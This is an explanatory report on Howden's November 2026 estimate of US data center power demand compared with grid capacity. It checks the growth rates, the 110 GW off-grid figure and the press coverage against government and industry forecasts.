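# Howden's November 2026 Report on Data Center Power Demand and the US Grid

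## What Howden reported and how the press covered it

Data centers are buildings full of computers, and the spread of artificial intelligence has made them one of the fastest-growing users of electricity in the United States. In November 2026 the press reported an analysis of that growth by Howden, an insurance broker. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, gave the main figures. Since 2000 the power going to US data centers has risen by an average of 19% a year, while the capacity of the US grid has risen by 2% a year. Data centers took about 5% of that capacity in 2025. To keep the same share through 2030 at current growth rates, they would have to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid. Howden put that at roughly 110 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Howden considers it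 unlikely that data centers will find that much power outside the grid.

The 58% is the share of data centers' power that would have to come from outside the grid in a hypothetical scenario. Howden assumed that data centers keep growing quickly, that the grid grows slowly, and that data centers take no more than their present share of its power. If 110 GW is 58% of the total, data centers would need about 190 GW in 2030, and the grid would supply about 80 GW of it.

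Lisay (2026), in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*, written for the trade publication Insurance Business, reported another finding, that power constraints are adding up to 72 months to data center construction times. Six years is the upper end of a range, and most projects could lose far less, but it is still well above what developers expect. Kathryn Burke of Marsh, another insurance firm, told Arshad that developers are counting on one to two years, and that she expects around 50% to 60% of projects to overrun.

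### Howden and its "supercycle" report

An insurance broker works for the buyer of insurance. The broker identifies the client's risks, describes them to insurers, negotiates price and terms, and arranges the policy. The insurer, not the broker, pays for any loss. Howden describes itself on its client page *Data centre insurance* as one of the ten largest brokers in the world and the third biggest producer to Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a marketplace where many separate groups of underwriters insure large and unusual risks, and a producer is a broker who brings them business.

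In *Data centres*, Howden's French arm describes the firm's services for data center clients. Before construction, it helps developers satisfy investors and match their contracts to their insurance. Once a site is running, it arranges cover for property damage, lost income and cyber risks, among other things. A finished data center earns nothing without electricity, so a broker has good reason to study the grid. Howden can also sell its services to readers alarmed by its findings, which is a reason to check its figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

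The power figures appear to belong to a Howden report titled *Insuring the Data Centre Supercycle*. Rosanes (2026) covered that report for Insurance Business in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* on September 15, two months before the power figures made news. Insurance Business later tagged Lisay's November article with the keywords "Howden data center supercycle report". Howden may have published everything in September, with the trade press covering the part about power only later, or it may have released that part separately. The analysis may therefore be older than the November 2026 news coverage.

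The September coverage dealt mostly with other dangers. Howden had compared the locations of working US data centers with severe weather records from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Rosanes reported that tornadoes and severe hail had struck sites in 155 locations over ten years, and that 20 of those locations accounted for around 80% of the affected floor space. Howden also discussed war, after Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1. On the same day as Rosanes's article, Willard (2026), in *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*, reported Howden's view that capital-market investors could take on some of the natural-disaster risk. (ILS, or insurance-linked securities, pay investors a yield for bearing insurance losses.) Rosanes mentioned power only in reporting a remark by Stuart Adam, head of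 natural resources at Howden US, that developers often choose these stormy sites for their access to power and space.

Howden's data on revenue at the exposed sites came from 451 Research, a part of S&P Global that tracks data centers. Arshad didn't name a source for the power figures, but 451 Research is a plausible one because it also forecasts data center power demand. Arshad also didn't say whether "grid capacity" in Howden's analysis means power plants or transmission lines.

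The power findings given here therefore come from press accounts. Arshad reported the growth rates, the 5% and 58% figures, the 110 GW figure and the judgment that such a level is unlikely. Lisay reported the 72-month figure. Arshad linked to Lisay's article as the source for Howden's analysis, so the two accounts are not independent.

### Power, energy and the meanings of capacity

Gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the amount that flows over a period. One gigawatt running for a full year comes to 8.76 TWh. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives a forecast of 366 TWh for US data centers in 2025, which averages about 42 GW over the year. Data centers draw more than their average at their busiest moments, and their suppliers must be able to meet that peak.

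Arshad followed Howden's 5% figure with a projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centers could use as much as 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 1.9% in 2018. The 12% and 1.9% are shares of electricity used, while the 5% is a share of capacity, so the three figures don't form a single trend. Because data centers run day and night while many power plants stand idle for much of the year, data centers make up a larger share of electricity used than of capacity.

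The term "capacity" is also ambiguous. Grid capacity is the most power that all the plants connected to the grid could produce together. Planners don't rely on all of it, because solar panels produce nothing at night and wind farms produce little in calm weather. They use firm capacity, the part of a plant's rated output that they can count on when demand is highest. The two figures can differ widely. Howland (2026), in *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*, reported that the consulting firm ICF forecasts 445 GW of new capacity, most of it solar and batteries, by the end of the decade. Yet ICF also found no spare capacity for demand growth beyond 2027 on two of the country's most important grids: PJM, which serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, and ERCOT, which covers most of Texas.

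Howden's 2% is ambiguous in the same way. In *The Great Power Up*, the law firm Foley & Lardner described net growth over two decades in plants that operators can switch on at will as "arguably close to zero", because old coal plants closed while most new construction was wind and solar. If Howden counted the rated output of all plants, the supply that planners can rely on has probably grown by less than 2% a year.

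A data center can use grid supply, on-site power from its own generators at or beside it, or both. Baxtel, a data center information service, counted more than 7.5 GW of on-site power projects under construction and over 60 GW in earlier stages. Even if developers built all of them, the total would fall well short of 110 GW.

Data center projects do not divide neatly into on-grid and off-grid. Uptime Institute, an industry body, found in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) that the largest proposals are AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build and run their own off-grid supply. Other developers plan to combine the grid with on-site generation on a smaller scale. Howden's *Construction Insurance for Data Centres* similarly distinguishes sites that use the grid and keep backup generators from sites that include their own power plant. Projects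 can also change category, since *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), from the energy research firm BloombergNEF, notes that developers intend many on-site gas plants as a stopgap until a grid connection arrives. A campus that runs on its own turbines in 2030 and joins the grid in 2032 would presumably count toward Howden's 58% at first and drop out later. Arshad relayed the phrase "off the grid" without a definition that would settle such cases.

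### How the coverage changed the findings

Insurance Business and the technology site TechRadar both ran the story on November 12. Lisay's headline described data center demand as "outpacing the grid tenfold", a fair if compressed comparison of two rates (19 divided by 2 is 9.5). The headline of TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* also compared rates, but in the summary beneath it Benedict Collins wrote that demand "currently outstrips supply by ten times", which compares amounts. His opening sentence repeated the claim with "current capacity" in place of "supply".

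That is a different statement, and it is false. Demand can grow ten times as fast as capacity without being ten times as large. According to the figures Arshad reported, data centers used about one twentieth of grid capacity in 2025, so demand at ten times capacity would be 200 times the 2025 level.

TechRadar could also have meant that developers have asked for far more power than the grid can spare. That shortfall is real, but the requests are nowhere near ten times the spare capacity. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* estimates that US grids have about 70 GW of spare generating capacity in their most constrained hours, compared with about 85 GW of new data center requests expected by 2030, or about 1.2 times as much. It also warns that operators face much tighter limits than the 15 GW difference implies.

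Fortune's article followed on November 22. Arshad correctly wrote that data center power use is growing ten times faster than the system meant to supply it. The headline was less precise because it described demand as "growing 19% a year", while the analysis gave 19% as the average since 2000. The rate in a recent year or a single state may differ from that average. S&P Global (2026), for example, forecast that data centers' demand for grid power in Texas would grow by 35.9% in 2026.

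The same headline opens with the words "mismatch in timing", directly before Howden's two growth rates, so a hurried reader will take the phrase for Howden's. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, used it in a September interview with Fortune to describe how much faster data centers need power than the grid can expand. He gave reasons that do not depend on Howden's numbers, including that utilities "got out of practice" during some 25 years of little demand growth. Arshad credited the phrase correctly in the body of the article. Much else in the article also comes from people outside Howden, including Burke's expectation of delays and a Cornell University study of electricity prices.

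In its headline, TechRadar also described the shortage as bringing the AI boom "to a grinding halt by 2030", and its summary mentioned a possible collapse by that year if new power sources do not come online. Both phrases are TechRadar's own, and Collins did not quote Howden for either. The strongest judgment Arshad attributed to the firm is that data centers are unlikely to get 58% of their power off the grid. In Howden's estimate, 2030 is only the year the calculation ends. If the 110 GW never appears, data centers could take more than 5% of the grid's capacity, or they could grow more slowly than they have been. Slower growth, even at half the former rate, would disappoint investors and AI companies but would not halt the industry.

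## The comparison of 19% and 2% annual growth

Howden's two growth rates are yearly averages since 2000. Yearly growth compounds, because each year's increase enlarges the base for the next one. A quantity that starts at V and grows at a constant yearly rate r will, after n years, have reached

V × (1 + r)^n

At Howden's 19% annual growth, a quantity grows by a factor of 1.19^25, or about 77, over the 25 years from 2000 to 2025. At the grid's 2%, it grows by a factor of 1.02^25, or about 1.6. A quantity doubles every four years at 19% and every 35 years at 2%.

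The formula can also be solved for the growth rate. For two values n years apart, the compound annual growth rate is the nth root of their ratio, minus one. Something that triples in five years, for instance, has grown by about 25% a year.

### The two rates in gigawatts

The ratio of the two rates doesn't depend on how much power data centers use, so it can't measure a shortage, although TechRadar treated it as if it did. The ratio would be 9.5 whether data centers used 0.5% of grid capacity or half of it. If they used 0.5%, a year of 19% growth would absorb about 5% of the capacity that the grid gained that year. If they used half, it would absorb nearly five times as much as the grid gained.

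Comparing the two in gigawatts requires the amounts as well as the rates. Arshad reported that data centers took 5% of grid capacity in 2025, but not how many gigawatts that was. A likely figure is in S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), where 451 Research put the grid power supplied to US data centers at about 64.4 GW in 2025. If that is 5% of grid capacity, total capacity is about 1,290 GW.

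That total is plausible. Buttel (2025), in *America’s Electricity Generation Capacity 2025 Update*, counted nearly 1,300 GW of large power plants for the American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities. The association's *America’s Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026) gave nearly 1,400 GW. With the larger total, data centers' share would be 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%.

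The table applies Howden's two growth rates to 64.4 GW and 1,290 GW. The calculations are not Howden's, and they illustrate the rates rather than forecast growth.

| Year | Growth in data center demand at 19% | Growth in grid capacity at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12.2 GW | 25.8 GW |
| 2028 | 17.3 GW | 26.8 GW |
| 2030 | 24.5 GW | 27.9 GW |
| 2031 | 29.2 GW | 28.5 GW |

For now the grid gains about twice as many gigawatts a year as data centers do. Their annual additions become roughly equal around 2030, and after that data center growth alone would absorb more than the grid gains. Applying the same rates back to 2000 gives a grid increase of about 500 GW over 25 years, eight times the roughly 64 GW added by data centers, even though the grid grew at about a tenth of the rate.

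### What the comparison in gigawatts leaves out

Those calculations assume that only data centers need more power and that every new gigawatt is equally useful to them. Both assumptions make demand look easier to meet than it is.

Demand from other customers is growing too. Foley & Lardner reported that forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand from all customers rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. Spread evenly, 166 GW is about 33 GW a year, more than the grid adds by growing 2% a year. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) compared its estimates with forecasts from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the reliability of the power system. The report calculated that data centers would account for 33% of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030, and other customers for the remaining two thirds.

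The reliability forecasts may be too high. They imply that US electricity use will grow by about 5% a year, but the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects generation to grow by 1.1% in 2026 and 2.6% in 2027. Forecasters disagree widely about how much electricity other customers will leave for data centers.

Owners also close old plants. Synapse Energy Economics (2026), a consulting firm, counted 106 GW of coal retirements in the ten years since 2016. At that pace, developers must build more than 10 GW a year to increase total capacity. If Howden calculated its 2% from total capacity at the start and end of the period, the rate already accounts for closures, unlike a count of newly built plants.

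Most of what developers now build is solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than their rated output suggests. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce at full power all the time. North American Clean Energy, a trade publication, reported EIA's 2025 capacity factors as 24.4% for large solar farms, 34.2% for wind farms, 58.4% for gas and 91.0% for nuclear. A data center drawing 1 GW around the clock therefore uses as much electricity in a year as about 4 GW of solar panels generate. Gas plants can supply more in an emergency than their capacity factor suggests, because operators choose not to run many of them for much of the year but can call on most of them when demand peaks.

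Finally, national totals don't show where the demand is. S&P Global forecast that data centers in Virginia would draw 16.6 GW from the grid in 2026, 27.7% more than in 2025. That implies about 13 GW in 2025, a fifth of national data center demand. A new solar farm in Nevada adds to US grid capacity but doesn't help supply Virginia.

### Data center electricity use since 2000

US government researchers have estimated data centers' electricity use several times since 2000, and their figures can be used to check Howden's 19%. Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007) made the earliest of these estimates in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) delivered at Congress's request. They estimated the number of servers, storage devices and network connections in use, multiplied each by its typical electricity use, and added an equal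 amount for cooling and power equipment. They estimated that data centers used 28.2 TWh in 2000 and 61.4 TWh in 2006, a compound annual growth rate of 14%.

Cheap, standard servers accounted for most of that rise. Their number grew from 4.9 million to 10.6 million in six years, and the average machine drew 225 watts in 2006, up from 186. Banks were moving customers online, hospitals were adopting electronic records, and new rules required companies to keep more of their data.

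Brown and colleagues expected electricity use to pass 100 TWh by 2011 if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace. A U.S. Department of Energy fact sheet likewise projected growth of 12% a year, which would have raised use from 61 TWh in 2006 to about 150 TWh by 2014.

Actual use in 2014 was less than half of that. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated it at 70 TWh (Berkeley Lab, 2016). It found that use rose by 90% between 2000 and 2005, by 24% over the next five years, and by only about 4% between 2010 and 2014. Server sales had slowed in 2009, probably because of the recession. Operators had also become less wasteful, having once "blasted air conditioning indiscriminately" through their buildings. Cooling and power equipment had used half of all data center electricity in 2006, so making them more efficient could save a lot of it.

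Brown and colleagues had calculated that wide adoption of the best existing practices could bring electricity use in 2011 below its 2006 level. The industry's use did not fall that low, but it ended up much closer to its 2006 level than to double that level.

The Berkeley researchers then expected total growth of only another 4% between 2014 and 2020. This time their forecast was too low. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows a rise from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023. According to Berkeley Lab's summary of the findings (2025), demand more than doubled between 2017 and 2023, largely because of AI servers. The latest estimate, from Smith and colleagues, is 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity use. They counted 30.9 million servers running that year, up from 16.3 million in 2018. About 4.2 million of them contained specialized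 AI chips, compared with almost none in 2018.

Researchers estimated all of these numbers from equipment sales and assumptions about how hard the equipment works, not from meter readings, and they revise their estimates. Berkeley Lab, for example, has published two estimates for 2014, 70 TWh and 58 TWh. The broad pattern is still fairly clear, with fast growth, then several nearly flat years, then fast growth again.

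| Period | Source | Change | Compound growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Brown and colleagues | 28.2 to 61.4 TWh | 14% |
| 2005–2010 | Berkeley Lab | up 24% | 4% |
| 2010–2014 | Berkeley Lab | up about 4% | 1% |
| 2014–2023 | Shehabi and colleagues | 58 to 176 TWh | 13% |
| 2000–2024 | Brown and colleagues; Smith and colleagues | 28.2 to 192 TWh | 8% |

### Why Howden's 19% is higher than the government figures

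No period in the table reaches 19%, and growth from 2000 to 2024 averages 8% a year. If data center demand had grown 19% a year to reach 64.4 GW, it would have been about 0.8 GW in 2000. Brown and colleagues estimated 28.2 TWh for that year, an average of 3.2 GW, or about four times as much. Their estimate includes small server rooms and closets in office buildings. Excluding those wouldn't close the gap, because the largest class of data center alone used 12 TWh in 2000, an average of 1.4 GW.

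Howden may have taken a simple average of the yearly growth rates instead of compounding them. That would raise the result, but by much less than the gap of about eleven points. For example, if demand grew by 38% one year and not at all the next, the simple average would be 19% and the compound rate 17.5%, a difference of only 1.5 points even with such a large swing.

A cruder method is to divide the total percentage increase by the number of years. For the government figures from 2000 to 2024, this gives 24% annual growth instead of 8%. That is higher than 19%, so Howden probably didn't use this method.

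Another possibility is that Howden measured something other than electricity use. The 64.4 GW from S&P Global is probably closer to the power that utilities must have ready. It can't be average consumption, because data centers drawing that much all year would use about 564 TWh, nearly three times the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues estimated for 2024. Smith and colleagues put data centers' average use at around 50% of the capacity of their grid connections, because operators install spare equipment and shut some of it down for maintenance. At 50%, 192 TWh corresponds to about 44 GW of connections. The two sources are therefore closer than they first appear, since S&P Global's figures imply about 52 GW for the same year and include cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues leave out.

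Measuring growth by connection capacity doesn't produce 19% either. If data centers in 2000 also used half of their connection capacity, that capacity was about 6.4 GW, and it grew 10% a year to reach 64.4 GW in 2025. Starting from the 3.2 GW average gives only 13% a year, and even that exaggerates the growth because it compares average use in 2000 with something closer to peak use in 2025.

The most likely explanation is that Howden's figures cover fewer kinds of data center. 451 Research counts "hyperscale" sites (very large ones run by companies such as Amazon and Google), leased data centers and cryptocurrency mines. It doesn't count companies' own server rooms, where much computing took place in 2000. Cloud computing had barely begun then and cryptocurrency did not exist, so a series limited to 451 Research's categories could well have started below 1 GW. Brown and colleagues cited an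 estimate that data centers for internet and hosting companies were growing by 13% to 20% a year in the mid-2000s, a range that includes Howden's 19%.

If Howden used such a series, part of the 19% growth is not new demand. When a company closes its own server room and rents space in the cloud, the total for cloud data centers rises, but the power its computing draws from the grid may stay the same or even fall. Howden's use of such a series is a guess, but it would explain both the high rate and the low starting point.

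Data center power demand is growing quickly now, even if its long-run average growth is below 19%. S&P Global reported that grid power to data centers rose by 25% in 2025, or about 13 GW, and had nearly tripled since 2020. The 2025 total exceeded the 58 GW that 451 Research had forecast in June for the end of the year. Howden's 19% overstates average growth for all US data centers since 2000 and understates growth over the past five years. Earlier projections of 12% annual growth and of almost no growth were both reasonable given the trends at the time, but both proved wrong within a decade.

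### The growth of grid capacity

US grid capacity has grown much faster than 2% a year in the past. According to EIA, it rose from 69.2 GW in 1950 to 234.8 GW in 1965, a compound annual growth rate of 8.5%. The grid was small then and households were still acquiring electric appliances. Later growth was slower.

Howden's 2% is close to the recent growth rate. Synapse Energy Economics found that in the ten years since 2016, wind, solar, geothermal and storage capacity grew by 250 GW and gas by 64 GW, while owners retired 106 GW of coal. The net gain is 208 GW. If total capacity was about 1,290 GW at the end of that period, it grew by about 1.8% a year. Smaller changes in nuclear, hydroelectric and oil-fired capacity would alter that figure slightly.

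Construction has sped up since. According to *New US electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, a summary of EIA data by the utility Great River Energy, developers added 53 GW in 2025, the most in any year since 2002, and planned another 86 GW for 2026. The 53 GW is about 4% of existing capacity, before subtracting retirements. Data center demand grew 25% that year, about six times that rate, compared with about ten times for the 19% and 2% figures.

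Sources differ on the size of the 2025 increase. pv magazine's *US adds 26.6 GW of solar in 2025 as renewables dominate* (2026) gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's total as 36.6 GW, nearly 90% of it solar and wind. That leaves less than 5 GW for everything else, so the commission probably left out most of the year's new batteries. Batteries make up 28% of what developers planned to add in 2026. They store electricity rather than generate it, so they can help a grid through its busiest few hours but can't run a data center for days.

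Synapse's figures also give a rough idea of how firm capacity has changed. Over the decade, gas gained 64 GW and coal lost 106 GW, a net decline of 42 GW. Whether total firm capacity rose or fell depends on how much of the 250 GW of new renewables and storage planners count on at peak demand. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, argues that wind and solar are not firm at all, and points out that panels in upstate New York can produce as little as 5% to 10% of their potential in winter. Grid planners generally count some wind and solar capacity as firm, with a larger share for solar farms where demand peaks on summer afternoons than where it peaks on winter evenings.

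At a capacity credit of about 17%, the new renewables and storage would just have replaced the lost 42 GW, leaving firm capacity unchanged. At 50%, which would be generous for so much wind and solar, firm capacity would have grown by about 83 GW over the ten years. That is about 8 GW a year, or annual growth of about 1% at most, compared with the 13 GW that data centers added in 2025. Comparing percentages is even less useful here than for rated capacity, because if firm capacity had not grown at all, the ratio of the two growth rates would be infinite, but data centers would still have added the same 13 GW.

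## The estimate that data centers would need 110 gigawatts off the grid by 2030

The 110 GW and 58% that Arshad reported imply that data centers would need about 190 GW in 2030, of which the grid would supply about 80 GW. Arshad did not state either figure.

### The growth rate behind the estimate

Those totals don't follow from 19% annual growth. At that rate, demand would rise from the 64.4 GW that S&P Global reported for 2025 to 154 GW in 2030. Reaching 190 GW would take growth of about 24% a year. If the grid grew by 2% a year and data centers kept the same share of it, the grid would supply them with 71 GW in 2030. They would then need about 83 GW from elsewhere, a quarter less than Howden's 110 GW.

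The mismatch remains even if 64.4 GW is the wrong starting point. Suppose that data centers got all their power from the grid in 2025, that their demand then grows at a yearly rate d, and that the grid grows at a yearly rate g. With a constant share of the grid, the part of their demand that they must meet off the grid after five years is

1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + d))^5

The starting amount cancels out. With demand growth (d) at 19% and grid growth (g) at 2%, the result is 54%, not 58%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even 19.5% and 1.5% give only 56%. If the grid grows at 2%, demand has to grow by about 21% a year to produce 58%. Matching Howden's estimate from a start of 64.4 GW requires demand growth of 24% a year, because the estimate's 80 GW of grid supply is also more than 2% growth would provide.

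Arshad wrote that the estimate applies "at current growth rates" and named no source for them. The phrase probably means the growth of the past few years, about 25% a year by S&P Global's figures. Readers would naturally take it to mean 19%, because that is the only growth rate for data centers in the article.

Howden may also have used a published forecast. In April 2026, 451 Research forecast that data centers' demand for grid power would grow 23% a year to reach 183.2 GW in 2030. US power plants have a capacity of nearly 1,400 GW, according to the American Public Power Association's latest count. If that capacity grows by 2% a year for five years, 5% of it will be about 77 GW. Subtracting 77 from 183.2 leaves 106 GW, which is 58% of the forecast demand and rounds to 110. Howden used 451 Research's data elsewhere in its supercycle report, as Rosanes noted. The match could be a coincidence,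 because other combinations of inputs give similar answers, but this calculation would explain both of Howden's figures.

If that is what Howden did, it combined a forecast for data centers with a historical average for the grid. It also probably left out campuses whose developers never planned to use the grid, because the 183.2 GW includes only demand for grid power.

Arshad's wording was "up to 58%", which suggests the top of a range, but the article gave no lower figure.

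### The assumption of a constant 5% share

The assumption of a constant share affects the result more than either growth rate. No physical limit or law holds data centers to 5% of grid capacity, and their share has never been stable. Howden's growth rates imply that the share was about 0.1% in 2000 and 2.3% in 2020, so it more than doubled in the last five years.

Holding the share at 5% would mean a sudden break with that trend. Data centers took about 13 GW more from the grid in 2025 than in 2024, but Howden estimates that their draw will grow by only about 15 GW in total over the following five years. Quartz (2026) cited a finding by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, that data centers now account for about half of the growth in US electricity demand. At that rate, their share of the total will soon rise above 5%.

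Assuming a constant share also means that new power plants barely change the estimate, because data centers would receive only one of every 20 gigawatts that developers add. If the grid grew by 4% a year instead of 2%, data centers would get 7 GW more in 2030. With demand growing at 19%, their off-grid need would fall from 83 GW to 75 GW.

Raising the share has a much larger effect. The table repeats the calculation for two levels of demand. The first is Howden's implied demand of 190 GW, with 80 GW as the 5% share. The second is the 154 GW that 19% growth would produce, with 71 GW as the 5% share.

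| Share of grid capacity in 2030 | Off-grid need if demand is 190 GW | Off-grid need if demand is 154 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 GW (58%) | 83 GW (54%) |
| 8% | 62 GW (33%) | 40 GW (26%) |
| 10% | 30 GW (16%) | 11 GW (7%) |

At a share of 11% or 12%, the off-grid need disappears altogether.

An 8% share is plausible. With demand at 190 GW, the grid would have to supply data centers with about 127 GW in 2030, 63 GW more than in 2025. Utilities would have to add just under 13 GW a year, the same amount they added in 2025. The remaining 62 GW is close to the total capacity of the on-site projects that Baxtel counted, although developers had started building only about 7.5 GW of it. A 10% share would be harder, since utilities would have to add 19 GW a year for data centers.

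There are good reasons to doubt that utilities can keep up even the 2025 pace. Data centers run day and night, so they need firm capacity, but much of the capacity developers are building is solar. An extra 63 GW would also use up most of the roughly 70 GW that S&P Global estimated US grids have to spare in their tightest hours, while other customers' demand is growing too. A national share of 8% would also mean a much higher share in Virginia, where data centers already cluster.

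Howden's 110 GW is therefore most useful as a benchmark for roughly how much power data centers would have to get from outside the grid to grow this fast without taking a larger share of the grid's power from everyone else. It is a poor guide to how much off-grid power they will build.

Most clean energy contracts signed by technology companies don't count toward the 110 GW either. S&P Global (2026) reported that the largest technology companies have contracted for 135 GW of clean capacity, 70% of it in the past two years. Under most of these contracts, a wind or solar farm sells its output through the grid, so the data center still needs a grid connection.

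### Other forecasts of data center demand

Few forecasters expect US data center demand to reach 190 GW by 2030. But the forecasts measure different things, and some of the disagreement disappears when they are converted to the same units.

James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reported that BloombergNEF forecasts 194 GW for US data centers in 2035. 451 Research expects almost as much in 2030. The 194 GW is probably peak demand or installed capacity, because data centers drawing that much around the clock would use about 1,700 TWh a year, more than 40% of all the electricity the US uses now. US electricity use would have to double by 2035 for 1,700 TWh to be 20% of the total, as in James's headline.

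Howden's figure is easy to confuse with one from Wood Mackenzie, another energy research firm, which also estimated 110 GW for 2030. Wood Mackenzie's figure, as reported in Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*, is the possible capacity of all US data centers, while Howden's is only the part of their power that would come from outside the grid. Wood Mackenzie also expects grid-connected data center capacity to nearly quadruple in four years. That implies current capacity of 30 GW at most, less than half of 451 Research's figure for 2025, so Wood Mackenzie and 451 Research must be counting different things.

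*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that US AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030. If all other data centers stayed at their 2025 level, the extra 45 GW would bring the national total to about 110 GW, far short of 190 GW.

Arshad cited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's projection that data centers could use up to 12% of US electricity by 2028. At today's level of US electricity use, 12% is about 490 TWh a year, an average of 56 GW. Because data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, that would require about 112 GW of grid connections. In October 2025, 451 Research forecast 108 GW for 2028, according to S&P Global (2025). That is close to the top of the laboratory's range when converted to gigawatts.

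Global forecasts cannot replace US ones. Quartz reported the IEA's finding that data centers' electricity demand grew by 17% worldwide in 2025 and by 50% at sites focused on AI, while 451 Research put the growth in US grid supply at 25%. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported the IEA's latest forecast and its count of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Those sites average more than half a gigawatt each. At that average, delays at a dozen of them would remove over 6 GW from the total.

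Global forecasts also differ widely. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) puts data centers at 7% of world electricity demand in 2035, while Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) puts them at 4% that year. The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* from JLL, a commercial property firm, forecasts about 100 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2030. That is less than the 119 GW that 451 Research expects US data centers alone to add to their grid demand from 2025 to 2030. JLL may be counting only the power for computers, not cooling, but that would explain only part of the gap.

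| Forecaster | Date | Scope | Measure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 Research (S&P Global) | April 2026 | US, excluding most company-owned sites | Grid power | 64.4 GW in 2025, 183.2 GW in 2030 |
| 451 Research (S&P Global) | 2026 edition | US | Electricity used | 366 TWh in 2025, 728 TWh in 2030 |
| Wood Mackenzie (Energy Connects) | 2026 | US | Data center capacity | Up to 110 GW by 2030 |
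| Epoch AI (Horton) | Cited October 2026 | US, AI only | Power | 5 GW in 2025, 50 GW by 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley (Arshad) | 2024 | US | Share of electricity used | Up to 12% by 2028 |
| BloombergNEF (James) | July 2026 | US | Power | 194 GW by 2035 |
| IEA (Morales) | November 2026 | World | AI data center power demand | Double by 2030 |
| JLL (JLL) | 2026 | World | New capacity | About 100 GW, 2026–2030 |
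| BloombergNEF (BloombergNEF) | November 2026 | World | Electricity used | 2,354 TWh by 2035 |
| Rystad Energy (Rystad Energy) | September 2026 | World | Share of electricity demand | 4% by 2035 |

The research firm Gartner's forecast is harder to compare with these because it concerns the mix of servers. Collins (2026), in *AI servers set to out-consume every traditional data center by 2027*, reported that AI servers would use more power than conventional ones by 2027, and that power consumption would exceed capacity by 2030. The second forecast must mean that demand will exceed supply, since data centers can't consume more electricity than they receive.

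### Duplicate and speculative projects

Utilities base their forecasts partly on the connection requests they receive, and many of those requests will never lead to a data center. *Powering AI*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, gives two reasons. Some developers submit several requests for the same project to see which one gets power first. Others have no customer yet and want to secure a place on the grid so that they can sell the project to a richer company that will build it. If a developer wants one 500-megawatt campus and applies in four places, the utilities will together receive requests for 2 gigawatts, four times what the campus needs.

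McKinsey compared the requests with its own scenario for 2030, in which data centers add about 84 GW of computing equipment and need about 120 GW of new power once cooling and other uses are included. The requests came to nine times the demand in the scenario. If that demand is the 120 GW, the requests total more than 1,000 GW, which is most of the capacity of the US grid. When McKinsey counted only contracted projects and those it expected to move forward within 12 months, the total was still about twice the demand in the scenario. Either many apparently solid projects will fail or McKinsey's scenario is too low, but the comparison alone doesn't show which.

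A forecast that ignores the inflated requests can still be high. If McKinsey's 120 GW refers to the US and comes on top of the 64.4 GW that data centers drew in 2025, the total is about 184 GW, almost the same as 451 Research's forecast.

Other estimates are lower. Energy Central's *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers* attributes about 90 GW of the forecast growth in US peak demand to data centers, but cites industry estimates of 60–65 GW after allowing for double counting, speculative sites and optimistic schedules. If data centers add 60–65 GW by 2030, their total demand would be around 125–130 GW. With a constant 5% share of a grid growing at 2%, they would need roughly 55 GW off the grid, half of Howden's figure.

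Projects with a real customer and plenty of money can also fail. Rystad Energy examined announced data center power projects one by one and concluded that over half of the pipeline is unlikely to be completed by 2035. It blamed connection queues, long waits for equipment, and permitting.

Demand forecasts overstate how much electricity data centers will actually use, because the shortage of power itself limits their use. Rob Gramlich of Grid Strategies told Fortune (2026) that utilities generally don't connect new customers they can't reliably serve. Some data centers will wait years for full service, and others will accept connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. A data center that is still waiting doesn't add to electricity consumption. Howden's implied 190 GW is what data centers would draw if they could get all the power they wanted, so actual use in 2030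 could be much lower even if that forecast is right.

Utilities and regulators have started to discourage speculative requests. BloombergNEF describes rules that let a project advance in the queue only after it reaches a minimum stage of development or its developer commits money. Kathryn Burke of Marsh told Fortune that utilities are asking developers for more money so that they aren't left with "stranded" investments if a data center isn't built. Requiring a deposit on each request makes it expensive to apply in several places for one campus. As these rules spread, queues should become a better guide to demand, and they may shrink even if no real projects are canceled.

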